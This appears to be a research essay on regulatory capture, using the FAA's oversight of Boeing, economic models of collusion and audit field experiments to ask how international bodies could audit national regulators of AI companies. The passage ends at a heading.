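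The panel's findings on retaliation were mixed. In 2021 Boeing had separated the administration of its ODA from its design engineers and business units, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate against unit members through pay and furlough rankings. Some unit members said that their leaders' behaviour had changed, or that they had received unrequested assignments, after concerns arose about interference. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones. Engineers' ordinary company supervisors, who could affect their pay and careers, also took part in the annual audits of the engineers' work for the FAA.

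The report does not include the number of unit members who had suffered in these ways. Without a later figure to compare with Boeing's 2016 survey, nobody outside the company can tell whether undue pressure has become less common. Boeing may not know either. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the company's efforts to protect the unit's decisions had worked, Boeing did not provide any.

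In its most important finding about the FAA, which takes up one sentence, the panel reported that agency staff described instances in which Boeing and FAA managers had reached agreements that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. If these accounts are right, some Boeing employees had taken a stricter view than FAA managers. House investigators had already reported managers overruling FAA specialists, but in these accounts the managers also overruled Boeing's unit members, whose loyalty to the company had been seen as the problem.

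The finding includes no dates or numbers. The panel looked at policies and events from 2009 onwards, so some of these agreements may have come before the Act. The interviewees may also have left out good reasons the managers had. Still, the panel took the accounts seriously enough to recommend that managers consult the oversight team before deciding a compliance dispute. It came across these accounts while reviewing Boeing, the ODA holder, as Congress had directed. Of its recommendations, 44 were for Boeing alone, seven were for the FAA and two were for both.

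The panel also found that FAA employees had been asking unit members for information beyond their delegated work, for instance about suppliers and quality control. It disapproved because this put the members in an awkward position with their employer. But these requests suggest that the FAA still wanted to know what was happening in the factory and may have had too few of its own people there to find out.

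The panel also showed how little a check of documents can reveal. Boeing's written safety management procedures followed ICAO and FAA frameworks, and the FAA had accepted the system in 2020 as meeting the intent of both. But many employees the panel talked to did not know what the system was for or how it affected their work. They doubted that the company's reporting portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems, and the panel could not confirm that anyone recorded those problems or dealt with them systematically. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the company's annual incentive award for 2022.

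The Senate Commerce Committee called for "a real SMS [safety management system] with teeth". According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency agreed in September 2024 with all 53 recommendations. It had also accepted most of the inspector general's recommendations before the crashes, so its agreement is weak evidence of change until it finishes the work.

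### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, before the panel had reported, a door plug came off Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9 (the MAX 9), as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The plug, about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. The crew landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

The main problem was the plug's installation rather than its design. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards, but all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces what happened at the factory in Renton, near Seattle. In September 2023 workers opened the plug so that a supplier's mechanics could repair some damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures called for a removal record,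 which would have triggered an inspection after the plug was put back, but nobody created one. The following evening, when none of the factory's door specialists was on duty, somebody closed the plug without replacing the bolts. Investigators never established who opened or closed it.

The only member of the door team who said he was proficient with every type of door was on leave on both days. The four other team members investigators interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors, and none had ever opened a plug. Boeing had lost many experienced workers after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired quickly to raise production. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had dropped from nearly 50% to between 25% and 30% in a decade. Another executive did not know of any assessment of how this might affect safety.

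A quality inspector signed off the rivet repair the day after the plug was closed. She told investigators that this involved checking that colleagues had signed for all the steps, not looking at the aircraft. By then, interior panels covered the plug. Boeing's records also showed 62 earlier times workers had opened or removed a plug, all with the proper paperwork, but a search of those records could not find openings that nobody had recorded.

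The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* put most of the blame on Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It also named the FAA as a contributor because the agency's surveillance and audit planning had not made Boeing fix the "repetitive and systemic" failures in its process for removing parts. Boeing had been breaking its own procedure for at least ten years, and the FAA had accepted successive corrections that had not worked.

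FAA inspectors may have had trouble seeing the pattern. The NTSB found that the FAA's surveillance, audit and records systems could not reliably identify recurring problems. It recommended that the agency keep surveillance and audit records for longer than five years and let inspectors use them. With only five years of records, an inspector might mistake a long-standing problem for a recent one or not know that a correction had already failed. Boeing's safety management system should have offered another chance to notice the risk, but it was still voluntary at the time, and the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* describes it as inadequate and without formal FAA oversight.

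Regulatory capture is not needed to explain these failures, since poor records and ineffective audits would have allowed them at a manufacturer with no political importance. The accident is also a poor test of most of the 2020 Act, which deals mainly with approving designs, because the missing bolts were a failure to build an approved design correctly. It does show that the crashes had not made the FAA demanding enough of Boeing on the factory floor. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said that the deficiencies should have been evident to Boeing and the FAA, which she called "the absolute last barrier of defense", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*.

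### What the FAA did next

The FAA grounded 737-9s with door plugs the day after the accident, faster than it had grounded the MAX in 2019. It then spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of the 89 checks on its production. The FAA's inspectors could evidently find many faults once they looked hard, which makes it harder to blame the earlier failure on a lack of skill.

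In October 2024 the transportation department's inspector general published an audit of how the FAA oversaw Boeing's production. The inspector general judged the FAA's processes for finding and resolving problems "not effective" and made 16 recommendations. ICAO's auditors had visited three months earlier and raised no significant safety concerns. The NTSB said much the same as the inspector general eight months after the audit.

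The strongest measure was a limit on production. In January 2024 the FAA said it would not let Boeing expand production of the MAX until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. This held Boeing to 38 aircraft a month, compared with about 52 before 2018. The limit probably held back production for only a few months, although it also stopped Boeing from planning a faster recovery. Boeing had been making between 30 and 38 a month before the accident, and its output fell well below that range in 2024 because of its own slowdown, closer inspections and a strike. It did not reach 38 again until the spring of 2025, and the FAA raised the limit to 42 that October.

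The FAA had also taken over issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to resume issuing them for both aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The agency argued that this would give its inspectors more time to watch how the aircraft were built.

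Letting Boeing issue MAX certificates again could be a reasonable use of scarce FAA staff, provided that inspectors spend the time saved on the factory floor. The FAA was issuing the certificates itself when Boeing finished the Alaska Airlines aircraft, and it did not notice the missing bolts, which were behind a wall panel. An inspector in the factory in September 2023 would have had a better chance of finding the open door plug than one who examined the finished aircraft.

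In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, though Boeing wanted five. When it renewed the ODA again in May 2025, after the door plug accident, it kept the three-year term rather than shortening it or returning to five years.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations, mostly in quality control, between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a MAX that the member had found noncompliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. If true, this is the kind of interference that Congress had outlawed less than four years earlier. The proposed fine equals about 18 minutes of Boeing's 2025 revenue. The FAA said it had used its full legal authority to set the amount, which suggests that the fine was small more because of limits set by Congress than because the agency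 was lenient.

The FAA approved the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in 2026 after years of delay. It required a costly redesign of the MAX 7's anti-ice system, although no crash had prompted the requirement.

### Restraint or reaction

One reading of these years is that the FAA now restrains Boeing at real commercial cost to the company. After the NTSB's findings in June 2025, the FAA said it had "fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing since the Alaska Airlines door-plug accident", CBS News reported. It capped production of Boeing's best-selling aircraft and held up two new models for years, which a regulator working for Boeing would hardly have done. It also took over issuing the 787's airworthiness certificates because of production defects, without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

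The other reading is that the FAA acts when an accident makes inaction embarrassing and relaxes when attention moves elsewhere. The agency's own statement partly supports this, since it dates the fundamental change to 2024, more than three years after Congress ordered reform. The trouble with removal records lasted ten years, through both MAX crashes, the hearings and the new law. Less than two years after the door plug came off, the FAA allowed Boeing to build faster and to issue some certificates again.

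The timing of the FAA's actions cannot show whether it was regulating well or following the news. A good regulator would tighten supervision after an accident and relax it once the company had improved, and a regulator that follows the news would do both at about the same times. The most useful evidence of why the FAA relaxed its supervision would be the standards it applied. The case that it was regulating well would be much more convincing if it had set numerical targets for defects and unfinished work before it considered raising the production cap, published Boeing's results, and refused an increase when Boeing missed a target. Choosing or loosening the targets after seeing the results would suggest that it was following the news.

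Inspection records would also help, because an outsider could compare the hours that FAA inspectors spent in Boeing's factories each month with the company's defect rates and with news coverage. If the hours fell as news coverage declined while defects stayed level, it would be hard to argue that the agency was responding to safety. An FAA official said in the Senate Commerce Committee hearing record *FAA Reauthorization One Year Later* (2025) that the agency had improved its guidance on planning inspections of manufacturers, but that is easier than increasing the time inspectors spend in factories.

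Staff departures would complicate the comparison, because a decline in supervision might reflect decisions about the federal workforce that had nothing to do with Boeing. Senator Tammy Duckworth said at the same hearing that 700 FAA employees had reportedly accepted a first offer to resign and that more than 2,000 were expected to accept a second. The Congressional Research Service later cited a lower estimate of about 1,200 departures in the 2025 fiscal year. Inspectors were not eligible for the offers, but the research service warned that the FAA might lose senior leaders and technical experts.

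Boeing could repeat its 2016 survey of unit members, with the same questions and an outside body to collect the answers. A large fall in the share who feel pressure would be good evidence that the reforms had helped the people they were meant to protect. It would be weaker evidence about FAA managers. The best evidence about them would be a full list of disputed certification decisions since 2020, showing what the agency's specialists advised, what the managers decided and how often smaller manufacturers won similar arguments. The Act's appeals procedure should have produced part of that list, but only for cases that somebody was willing to appeal. An engineer who expects to lose, or fears for a promotion, may never do so.

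## What theory and experiments say about auditing a captured regulator

Since the 1970s, economists have been modelling incentives in regulation, such as the prospect of promotion that keeps an engineer quiet. Their models help explain when an audit could and could not detect capture. Researchers have tested some of the remedies in field studies of factories and town councils.

### What companies want from a regulator

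In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He thought they wanted four things from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, rules that hurt rival products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. Some of his examples came from aviation. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, whether or not they carried mail. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the industry, had not let in any new trunk airlines since 1938.

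Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, since trucks competed with railroads mainly on short trips. The limits followed this pattern, and the three factors explained about half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

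This method's weakness is that it infers a rule's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. According to a ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, he overclaimed in his most famous line. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he did not use that phrase in it.

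Stigler's entry barriers poorly describe what Boeing wanted for the MAX. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms get regulation weakened instead of extended. They think pressure to weaken regulation is probably now more common than pressure to extend it.

An audit might detect corrosive capture if the regulator stopped doing inspections or let its rules lapse. It would have more trouble detecting the older kind of capture, in which a regulator protects established firms, because such a regulator may have many rules and enforce them strictly. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, where large companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can. These rules may benefit patients while also favoring established companies. A state can therefore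 earn good marks from ICAO for its extensive rules whether or not its regulator is captured.

### Paying for silence

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of collusion involving a principal, a supervisor and an agent. For the MAX, the principal would be Congress, acting for passengers, the supervisor would be an FAA official, and the agent would be Boeing. In the original model, the supervisor may discover the agent's true costs, which the agent would prefer to hide because it profits when the principal doesn't know them. In a simplified version, the hidden information can be a design flaw instead.

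Suppose the official finds evidence of a flaw and can report or hide it, but cannot fabricate evidence. Let R be what the company would lose through redesign, delay or extra training if the official reported the flaw. Let w be what the official gains by reporting, such as a bonus or a better reputation. The company can offer favours for silence, but a favour is usually worth less to the official than it costs the company, because it may be a vague promise of a job and accepting it is risky. Let k, between 0 and 1, be the value to the official of each dollar the company spends on favours.

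The company would spend at most R, which is worth kR to the official. It can therefore buy silence when

kR > w

It need only spend slightly more than w ÷ k, and it keeps the rest of R. To prevent the deal, the principal must make honesty pay at least as well, which requires w ≥ kR.

If reporting a flaw would cost the company $1 million on each of 200 aircraft, R is $200 million. Even if k is only 0.1, the official would need a $20 million reward for reporting it. No government pays its inspectors that much, so it has to reduce k or R instead. Rules on gifts and later employment reduce k. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) finds that the threat of capture leads to "low-powered" incentives for regulated firms, under which a firm's profit depends less on its performance and so less on what the regulator reports. This reduces R. Such incentives are practical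 for an electricity company whose prices the government sets, but Congress does not set the price of an airliner.

The principal can also send an auditor to check the supervisor. If the auditor discovers a concealed report with probability a, and the official then suffers a penalty F, the condition for preventing the deal becomes

w + aF ≥ kR

A severe penalty is useless if the probability of detecting an omission, a, is close to zero. An ICAO audit hardly raises that probability, because a file can show that an issue was resolved no matter what the official left out.

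How easily the official can hide something also depends on the kind of evidence. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows in a similar model that the possibility of collusion does not make the principal worse off if the supervisor's report is "hard" information. A recorded reaction time of more than ten seconds is fairly hard. An engineer's opinion that ordinary crews would react slowly is softer, and a manager can dismiss it without hiding or falsifying anything.

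Collusion can also begin before the supervisor has any evidence to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a payment to stop monitoring. This leaves no suppressed report to find, but it leaves a gap in the inspection records that ICAO auditors could detect through their questions on surveillance. A careful supervisor would avoid leaving that gap by still visiting the factory but not inspecting anything important.

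This can happen without bribes. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which companies threaten a regulator with political or legal retaliation. If reporting a flaw would expose the official to a loss of T, perhaps through a senator's complaint to the head of the agency, the reward for honesty must rise to kR + T. When T is larger than w, the official stays silent without receiving any favour. FAA staff told MITRE about companies that went over their heads to senior leaders or Congress, which is closer to this model than to bribery.

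The honest principal is probably the least realistic part of the model in Boeing's case. In the model, Congress wants the truth and designs rewards that bring it out. But Congress told the FAA to delegate more in 2012 and 2018, and its members also have jobs and exports to consider. This fits Stigler's theory, in which politicians supply regulation to industry. Passengers in Indonesia and Ethiopia wanted the truth about the MAX as much as anyone, but they had no means of rewarding or punishing an FAA official.

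### Does the MAX case pass the test?

Carpenter and Moss hold that anyone claiming capture must give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Motive alone is not enough, because Boeing had a motive to weaken every rule that cost it money, including the ones that the FAA enforced properly.

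The most obvious definition of the public interest here is the FAA's duty to put safety first. By that standard, the agency should not have certified an aircraft on which a single faulty sensor could repeatedly push the nose down. The standard is a weaker basis for criticizing delegation. If the public interest is what elected representatives repeatedly vote for, one of the measures Carpenter and Moss consider, then the FAA served it by delegating heavily, because Congress had repeatedly voted for delegation. Critics would have to argue that Congress itself had been captured or mistaken.

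The second requirement is a shift in policy. The strongest example is the rudder cable dispute, in which the FAA went against its own specialists and review panel. The inspector general's 2012 memo and later accounts of managers overruling staff suggest that this was not the only case, but they do not establish how often it happened.

Boeing's own documents are unusually good evidence of its intent, especially the 2013 minutes about how to describe MCAS. Connecting that intent to an effect is harder. Boeing got its way on MCAS largely because the FAA's engineers did not understand the system, so the company did not need to influence them. The FAA did understand the rudder cable issue, but the known part of Boeing's effort there is an argument that changes would be impractical and would affect its schedule. Companies are entitled to make such arguments, and the managers who accepted this one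 may have believed it.

The certification of MCAS therefore does not meet the standard. The claim that Boeing had captured some of the managers who settled technical disputes comes much closer and seems more likely than not, but there is still no proof that Boeing's pressure changed their decisions. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board perhaps the closest American case to a full demonstration, but even there they find the evidence of what the industry did insufficient.

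They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a new regulator, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. If the FAA was captured, the capture was weak, because passengers would be in more danger if nobody certified aircraft, and the agency did impose costs on Boeing, such as the redesign of the MAX 7's anti-ice system. Weak capture is harder for an auditor to find, because most of what the regulator does is still worth doing and would pass an honest inspection.

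### Capture against the other explanations

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter in the same book, Carpenter complains that few studies rule out other reasons why an agency's decisions match an industry's wishes. The MAX case has three obvious explanations other than capture, and each is supported by at least one fact that the others explain badly.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Fact that fits it much better than the others |
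|---|---|---|
| Understaffing | The FAA's Boeing office had about two dozen engineers for all of the company's airliners. | FAA teams also missed inspections at other companies, including one that makes aircraft interiors. |
| Honest error | Boeing and the FAA relied on guidance that assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. | Part of that assumption dates from 1968, long before anyone designed MCAS. |
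| Deception | Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. | They hid its wider use from the people who set training requirements, who might have objected. |
| Capture | FAA managers overruled specialists who had found a Boeing design unsafe. | The FAA certified the rudder cable design after its own review panel had largely backed the objectors. |

Capture would explain the last fact, and so might an honest error of judgement by the managers, but ignorance or a shortage of staff would not.

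The explanations also apply to different decisions. Understaffing helps explain why the FAA delegated so much. Error and deception help explain why it misunderstood MCAS, and capture, if it existed, helps explain why some disputes ended in Boeing's favour. Even with twice the staff and no bias towards Boeing, the FAA might have accepted the four-second assumption, and it might have approved the rudder cable even if it had seen every Boeing document.

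### A trial with pollution auditors

Nobody can rerun the MAX's certification with more independent checkers, but researchers ran a similar experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

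For two years, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings at the same places in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

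Audits were unreliable at the plants that kept the old system. These plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably skipped some measurements. For particulates, an air pollutant, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, with most readings just below it. The back-checks found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

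Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much the readings normally vary. Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator usually saved its worst penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, while a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to get much more than a letter.

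The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Tirole's model would predict a similar result, since an official has less reason to fear losing a good salary if nobody is likely to discover the corruption.

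### What carries over to auditing states

The old arrangement in Gujarat resembles Boeing's unit more than ICAO's audits, because Boeing employs the people who make findings on its aircraft. A state cannot choose a lenient ICAO team, so ICAO's programme mostly does not have the problem that assigning auditors at random would fix.

Back-checks are more promising, depending on what they check. A second team could repeat a random fifth of ICAO's 790 questions, about 158, and compare its answers with the first team's. That would catch careless or lenient auditors, but it would not help with questions that a captured regulator can answer truthfully, because both teams would find the same surveillance programme and mark it satisfactory. The engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution itself. The equivalent in aviation would be for outside engineers to repeat the technical work behind a random sample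 of the findings that a company had made for its regulator. A fifth of the MAX's 91 certification plans would have been about 18.

This would be slow and expensive, and the answers would be less clear than a pollution reading because two competent engineers can disagree about how quickly a pilot will react. The sample might also have missed MCAS. If the plans covering it had counted as one of the 91, a random choice of 18 would have included it only about one time in five. The auditors would therefore do better to choose new and dangerous features more often than routine ones, but they would still need some random choices because Boeing had not presented MCAS as new.

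The Gujarat regulator could also shut down a plant. ICAO has much less power over a large state, and an accurate report might change little if no government was willing to act on it.

Italy is a closer comparison because its auditors were checking governments. Professional auditors review the budgets of Italian municipalities, and mayors chose these auditors until a 2011 reform. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) studied what happened when the national government began assigning them by lottery. Each municipality switched when its auditor's term expired, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli could compare municipalities that had switched with those still waiting.

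Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both were about 1% or lower. Municipalities with randomly assigned auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax, apparently from buildings the authorities had previously overlooked, rather than by cutting spending. The effects were larger where local corruption investigations or a locally resident auditor had suggested a higher risk of capture.

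The national government wanted a bigger surplus, but residents may not all have agreed. The auditors also advised on the budget throughout the year, so they had more influence than a team that visits for two weeks. Still, the study shows that auditors' personal and career ties can affect how a government behaves. Under the old system, a mayor could reappoint an auditor for a second term, and the reform had a stronger effect where it replaced an auditor still in a first term. The hope of reappointment may have influenced these auditors much as the hope of an industry job influences a regulator. The study is only indirect evidence about "revolving doors", since none of the auditors was going to work for a company they had regulated.

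Independence may also mean less expertise. In a later summary, Vannutelli reports that the effects increased with the auditors' expertise, and suggests a possible trade-off between bias and information. The problem is acute in aviation because the people who know most about Boeing's flight controls have usually worked for Boeing. An auditor with no connection to the company might not understand what the engineers were saying.

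### How much a high score tells us

The value of an audit as evidence of capture depends on how differently captured and independent regulators perform in it. An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose that 20 of every 100 regulators are captured, and that 90% of captured regulators and 95% of independent ones receive a high score. Then 18 captured regulators and 76 independent ones score high. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a high scorer is captured is

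18 ÷ (18 + 76) ≈ 19%

The probability was 20% before the audit, so the high score has barely changed it. A low score would raise it to 33%, but only six regulators in 100 would get one.

Repeating the audit does not help much. Even if each audit were independent of the last, which is unlikely when the questions are the same, a regulator would need 15 high scores in a row to bring the probability down to 10%. If the audits were as far apart as ICAO's last two audits of the United States, that would take more than two centuries.

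Marking the same questions more strictly would not help much either, because independent regulators would also fail more often. The auditors need questions or tests that captured regulators are more likely to fail than independent ones. The figures below are also invented and again assume that 20% of regulators are captured.

| Audit | Captured regulators that pass | Independent regulators that pass | Chance of capture after a pass | Chance of capture after a fail |
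|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present questions | 90% | 95% | 19% | 33% |
| Same questions, stricter marking | 60% | 65% | 19% | 22% |
| Outside engineers repeat a sample of findings | 50% | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Confidential interviews and a review of disputes | 30% | 90% | 8% | 64% |

The last two audits are more informative because they look for things that a captured regulator would have trouble arranging. In the review of disputes, auditors could take every case in which the regulator's specialists disagreed with a manufacturer, remove the company's name and the outcome, and ask outside engineers how they would have decided it. If managers had sided with the dominant company far more often than the outsiders did, but had not done the same for smaller firms, understaffing or deception would not easily explain the difference. The review would not be perfectly blind, because engineers might recognise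 a Boeing design without the name.

Advance notice makes any of these tests less informative. Suppose only 70% of captured regulators would score high on the current questions if the auditors arrived unannounced. A high score would then lower the probability of capture to about 16%. If 18 months of preparation raises that share to 90%, as in the original example, most of this information is lost.

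Of every 100 regulators, even the best audit in the table would fail 14 captured ones and eight independent ones, so more than a third of the fails would be mistakes. A fail should therefore lead to a closer investigation by people with the power to demand documents before anyone makes a public accusation. ProMarket discusses a proposal by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse to have inspectors general assess capture. They have the investigative tools, but the writer worries that they are too busy, and that universities, the obvious alternative, depend too much on government and corporate money.

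### Looking for the conditions instead

A defender of ICAO's audits could accept all of this and reply that auditors don't need to detect capture itself, because they can look for conditions that make it more likely. A regulator with too few engineers has to rely on the company's analysis, and one that pays badly will lose its best people to industry. ICAO already asks about staffing, competence and the supervision of delegated work.

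This is a good reply, and the arithmetic can support it. Suppose that a third of regulators are badly understaffed, and that 30% of those are captured, compared with 15% of the rest. The overall rate is still 20%. An auditor who finds bad understaffing should raise the estimated probability of capture from 20% to 30%, a much larger change than the high score produced. The finding is useful even if the regulator is independent, since it needs more engineers either way. A government can also hire them without admitting that anyone has been disloyal.

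But the information is lost if auditors add the answer to hundreds of others and publish only the total. ICAO would have to report the findings on staffing and delegation separately, and look at the offices that deal with the largest manufacturers as well as the agency as a whole. For example, the FAA's staffing model left out the office that supervised Boeing. An ICAO auditor who asked for that office's figures in 2015 would have discovered the gap, but ICAO did not visit between 2007 and 2024.

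## What the case implies for states that host leading AI companies

Some researchers want an international body to audit how governments oversee AI companies, much as ICAO audits how they oversee aviation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed version, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries by how well they regulate AI. Only a few countries host the companies that build the most capable models, so the organisation would soon have to judge a regulator in the FAA's position, supervising powerful domestic companies that its own government wants to succeed.

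### Proposals to audit AI regulators

Under the 2023 plan, the organisation would certify states and leave national regulators to oversee the companies. It would check that a state had written the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Each regulator might license AI models that take more than a certain amount of computation to train, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. If a state failed, certified states would refuse to import products that relied on its AI and could stop selling it specialised chips. The plan includes an option to make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate.

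ICAO assesses whether a state has put the elements of an oversight system into practice. Trager and colleagues would probably add an assessment of results, like the one used by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards and judges countries on 11 outcomes. This is an improvement because it might expose a regulator that has excellent procedures but little effect.

But the plan also keeps the international auditors away from the companies. National regulators would deal with them, partly to reassure host governments that worry about losing industrial secrets. The company itself or a third party would evaluate each proposed model. The auditors would therefore be reading a regulator's account of evidence that may have come from the company, much as ICAO's auditors did in Washington. The organisation could monitor companies directly, but only for states that asked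 it to, and a government protecting a national champion probably would not ask. (Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though it says that it does not necessarily represent their employers' views.)

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. His proposed agency would monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually send in its own inspectors, which would bring auditors closer to the evidence. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. However, the agency would also have to promote AI and spread its benefits, which would give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it monitors.

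Both penalties work best against states that depend on others. Belfield's chip agreement would build on existing export controls, which the United States largely designed, so the threat of losing chips would hardly worry the US government. An import ban would hurt American companies, but it would also hurt every country whose businesses use their products. In 2019 governments could ground one Boeing model and let the others fly, and even that was expensive for their airlines. Few governments would cut themselves off from a whole country's AI because an auditor found its regulator too lenient.

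A severe penalty would also put pressure on the auditors. ICAO's overall score has few automatic consequences, so a powerful state has little reason to interfere with it. States would have more reason to try to control a body that could shut American or Chinese AI out of foreign markets. Trager and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation and that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that weakened the agreement.

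Other proposals have borrowed from ICAO. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites it as an organisation that monitors jurisdictions and sometimes checks whether they enforce their rules. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), several later papers combine features of ICAO with those of nuclear, climate and physics organisations. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that a world body for AI should harmonise standards, run incident reporting and coordinate enforcement. None of these functions would require the body to audit its members' regulators.

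The nearest thing to an actual audit is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference. It assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did better on institutions and organisation than on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. ICAO found a similar gap in aviation, where states are better at writing safety procedures than at acting on them.

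The report is right to caution against treating its results as a ranking, because public documents cannot show whether a regulator goes easy on one company. They can show that a country has no regulator, no trained staff or no way to report an incident, and many countries still have such gaps in AI oversight. As of September 2026, the United States had not passed a comprehensive federal law on advanced AI, and none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An ICAO-style audit would probably be most useful now, while the gaps are basic. It would become less informative about host states once they had the laws, manuals and staff that the FAA had in 2017.

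### How much the companies check themselves

Belfield thinks governments could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because so few can afford to train the most advanced models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all three. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask experts, who often work for the companies.

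The FAA had the legal power to certify the MAX and delegated much of the work to Boeing. Most governments have never had an equivalent power over AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a system that companies built largely for themselves through voluntary commitments and "frontier safety policies". In these policies, a company sets out which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what precautions it would take at each level of capability. It then usually runs its own tests, decides which level the model has reached and chooses whether to release it.

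Boeing chose how to rate the hazard from MCAS, but the FAA set the categories and the probabilities attached to them. An AI company that writes its own policy can choose the categories as well as the rating, and can revise them when they become inconvenient. A revision may be justified, since early thresholds were partly guesses. To judge whether it is, an outsider needs to see the old and new versions, the test results and any internal objections.

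A company can also have auditors certify its management system against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, which covers policies, procedures and accountable people across an organisation (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). Certification may help a disorganised company, but Boeing's safety management system also looked sound on paper.

The UK AI Security Institute provides some outside checking. Qiao and colleagues report that in December 2025 it published a review of its research on more than 30 advanced systems. How much an evaluator can learn depends on its access. An evaluator with "black-box" access uses a model as a customer would and studies the answers, while one with "white-box" access can examine the model's internal numbers and may be able to retrain it. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), when tests need deep access and security clearance, government institutes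 may be able to run them only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. The institutes able to examine a company's models most closely would then belong to the governments with the most to gain from its success.

### What evaluators could and could not do

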